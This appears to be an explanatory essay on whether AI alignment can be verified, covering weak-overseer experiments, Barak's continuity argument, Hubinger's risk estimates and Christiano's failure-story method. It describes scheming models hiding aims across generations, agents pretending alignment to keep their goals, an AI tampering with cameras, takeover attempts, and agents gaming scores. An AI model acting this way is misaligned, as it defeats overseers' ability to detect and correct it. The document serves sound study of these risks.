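- Training might remove only the misconduct that a human overseer would catch. The model would then behave well towards every overseer up to human level, including the artificially weak ones in his experiment, and fail only above it. Language models make this hard to avoid, because the human text they learn from already teaches them what people would notice.

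The experiment with weak overseers could also produce evidence against his view that people can choose methods with no special reason to break. Researchers could develop a remedy with one overseer, predict that it will hold with a stronger model, and then check. If remedies worked at every level until the model could overpower its overseer, and then failed for reasons nobody had identified beforehand, his view would be hard to maintain.

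Alfour also said he would be very surprised if somebody built a general agent that could learn new things and act in the real world, and nobody then made it improve itself uncontrollably and kill everyone. Agents have since worked on real computers for long periods without that outcome. This is some evidence against his prediction, though he could argue that these agents don't yet learn in the sense he meant.

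### Small steps between generations

Commenters on AI forums have argued for continuity more generally, based on how deep learning works. Researchers can usually try a technique on a small model and then on a range of larger ones, and the results tend to carry over between neighbouring sizes. If a technique that works on large models also works on small and medium ones, developers can improve it by ordinary engineering. This approach fails only if the largest models need a technique that doesn't work at any smaller size. Gao and colleagues' curves are a good example of such regularity, but the April 2026 supervision method that had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 is a warning that a step can be larger than researchers realise.

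Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, made this case against Yudkowsky and Soares in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He complained that they dwell on accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the crews that came home, which makes sense only if there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. Their book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, with a greater reward on each rung until the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak thought experience with AI so far did not fit this picture.

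In the discussion that followed, Barak described a sequence of models with steadily growing abilities, each deployed before the next arrives. He argued that developers never have to jump from preventing jailbreaks to preventing a takeover, because each new problem is only slightly harder than the ones they have already met. For this progression to break without warning, some model would have to hide its aims, care only about taking over, identify with later models and wait several generations for one of them to act. He thought this combination unlikely. He expected people to notice any tendency to act covertly, in ordinary use if not in the laboratory, well before it could kill everyone. He accepted that if AI systems were running much of the economy and all turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction.

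Another commenter described a possible gap in the sequence. Suppose models can reliably hide their aims from ability level 10 but can't take over until level 20, and every scheming model is content to let a later one succeed. Researchers can then study schemers only below level 10, but their methods have to work up to level 20. Just below level 10, a model that has stopped misbehaving may only have become slightly better at hiding, and researchers can't easily tell which. Schemers that are bad at hiding may also differ from good ones in other ways. Barak agreed that this was one of the hardest cases to study. He still expected useful results from current models, though he said one might be that the problem grows with scale and has no good solution yet.

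Failed attempts at takeover could reveal the problem earlier. An AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals to arrive soon. A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* accepts this but points out that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new environment. That seems right, but the attempts would be useful evidence if the chance of success rose gradually between them and each fix still worked at the next level.

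Soares expects the sequence to fail for another reason. He thinks a system's abilities will at some point begin to extend to new kinds of task very quickly, and that its good behaviour will not extend with them. He calls this the sharp left turn. If it happens within one generation, the sequence of models will not help much.

The 2026 incidents fit Barak's expectation that failures will be visible, since agents broke rules in ways that left extensive records. But a visible failure is useful only if somebody understands it in time, and OpenAI missed several signs in May. His position would be weakened most if people discovered, for instance by examining a model's internal workings, that it had concealed an aim through several generations of testing and use.

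### Only the easy version so far

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, thinks current models are mostly well aligned but is not very reassured by this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) starts from a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that ranks how difficult alignment might be, from trivial, through building a steam engine and landing on the Moon, to solving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults that they can detect, the problem is at most as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He worries that the evidence so far would look much the same if the problem were as hard as landing on the Moon.

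One reason is that people can still read what current models do and judge it, which will stop working when models do things too complex for people to follow. The other is that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch. They wrote down their bad reasons, and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible causes, and the essay reviews them:

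| Possible cause | Hubinger's 2024 estimate | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a model with bad aims | 5–10% | Reduced to 1–5%, because larger models have remained predictors |
| Later training brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | This has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long training on tasks that involve influencing the world creates an agent with its own aims | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and researchers have barely met it |

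The last cause would start with companies wanting AI that can, for example, run a business for years. Training for that rewards gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' aims so that they could keep their own. Once an agent is pretending, its behaviour earns full reward, so training no longer corrects its aims.

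When people can't check the result, they have to choose a training method they already trust, which Hubinger calls "one-shotting alignment". He suspects that the strongest evidence for such a method will come from trying it on models with planted flaws. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* notes that researchers can measure success and failure in these models. Szablewski and colleagues' results varied with the recipe for planting the flaw, so the method would need to work on flaws planted with many recipes. Even then, nobody could be sure that the real flaw resembled any of the planted ones.

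#### Can each model align the next?

A reply to Hubinger compared AI to bridges, whose builders learn from each collapse. It argued that no single new model will be able to take over, so developers can fail many times and recover. It also argued that an aligned model can help align the next one, which is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training. The process would then work like a proof by induction, in which each case establishes the next. The reply cited a sandwiching experiment in which people with AI assistance supervised a stronger model well.

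Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope but raised two objections. If developers use a misaligned model to design its successor, the model doesn't need to take over itself, because it can pass on its aims and leave the takeover to a later model. He also thought that ability grows exponentially, so the gap between each model and the next keeps widening.

Another commenter replied that this depends on the units. If each generation can handle tasks twice as long as the last, the lengths might run 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gaps are then 1, 2 and 4 hours, but each is a single doubling. Progress has been roughly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

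The important question is which of these measures predicts how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In Engels and colleagues' games, a constant gap in Elo rating means constant odds of winning, but in a game like Backdoor Code, even a constant gap in general ability would gradually favour the opponent.

The comparison with induction also sets a high standard, because every step of a mathematical proof must be certain. If each of twenty steps had an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is only about 67%. Others doubted that the sandwiching result would last, because people and AI systems currently have complementary skills, and the advantage of combining them may disappear when AI is better at everything. The models had also learned from text by experts, and no text by superhuman experts exists.

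Hubinger lowered his estimate about text prediction after larger models behaved as he had expected. He would have reason to lower his largest estimate too if researchers trained models for a long time on tasks such as running a business, then checked inside the models and found no concealed aims. There would be less reason to hope that each model can align the next if a trusted model and its monitors approved a successor that later proved to have been hiding its aims.

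### Looking for a story in which the method fails

Christiano had proposed a different way of judging safety methods in 2021. Instead of relying on experiments to show that a method works, he would reject any method for which he could think of a plausible story ending in *egregious misalignment*, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He would then change the method until the story no longer worked, and look for another one. Three rounds of this show how it goes:

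| Method | Story in which it fails |
|---|---|
| An AI predicts the video that cameras would record after each plan, and people choose the plan whose video they like best | The AI finds a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks better than any real outcome |
| AI assistants point out consequences of the plan that people would miss | The AI knows facts that the assistants can't extract, such as which program is running on a computer that no camera shows |
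| Developers choose a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the video | The model describes the world in atoms, and adding the facts that people care about makes it more complicated without improving its predictions |

The stories also have to hold up when checked. Christiano noticed that his last one was impossible as told, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. A version with a less detailed model of the world still seemed possible, so he still counted it as an objection.

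Toy problems are a stricter test in Christiano's approach than on a graded scale. He wanted methods that work in every plausible case, including simple and extreme ones, so he could reject a method if it failed in a single toy case. This let him work quickly, since thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than measuring how it behaves in practice. He also didn't need to know what future AI would look like, because he was already considering many possibilities.

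The drawback is a much higher standard, which may be impossible to meet. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. The standard can also exclude methods that would have worked well enough. For example, it rules out training on human judgements, although developers have relied on such training for years and Hubinger considers the resulting models mostly well aligned. Christiano thought the failure in his story was likely eventually, but possibly a long way off.

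He also did not think this could replace experiments altogether. He expected convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a way for the method to go wrong, rather than a proof of safety. Researchers would still have to measure, for instance, whether a safe method needs 1.01 times or 101 times the resources of an unsafe one. He hoped that a method's safety would come to depend on a few clearly defined quantities like this, because researchers could then study how they change with scale. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only experiments would matter.

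Researchers have to use judgement to decide which stories are plausible. If someone finds a plausible story, researchers can examine it in detail, but if nobody finds one, that may reflect the limits of their imagination. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents gamed their score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, which is a reason for caution. Christiano's method would look far less reliable if an algorithm survived years of searching and then failed in an experiment for a reason that seemed simple afterwards.
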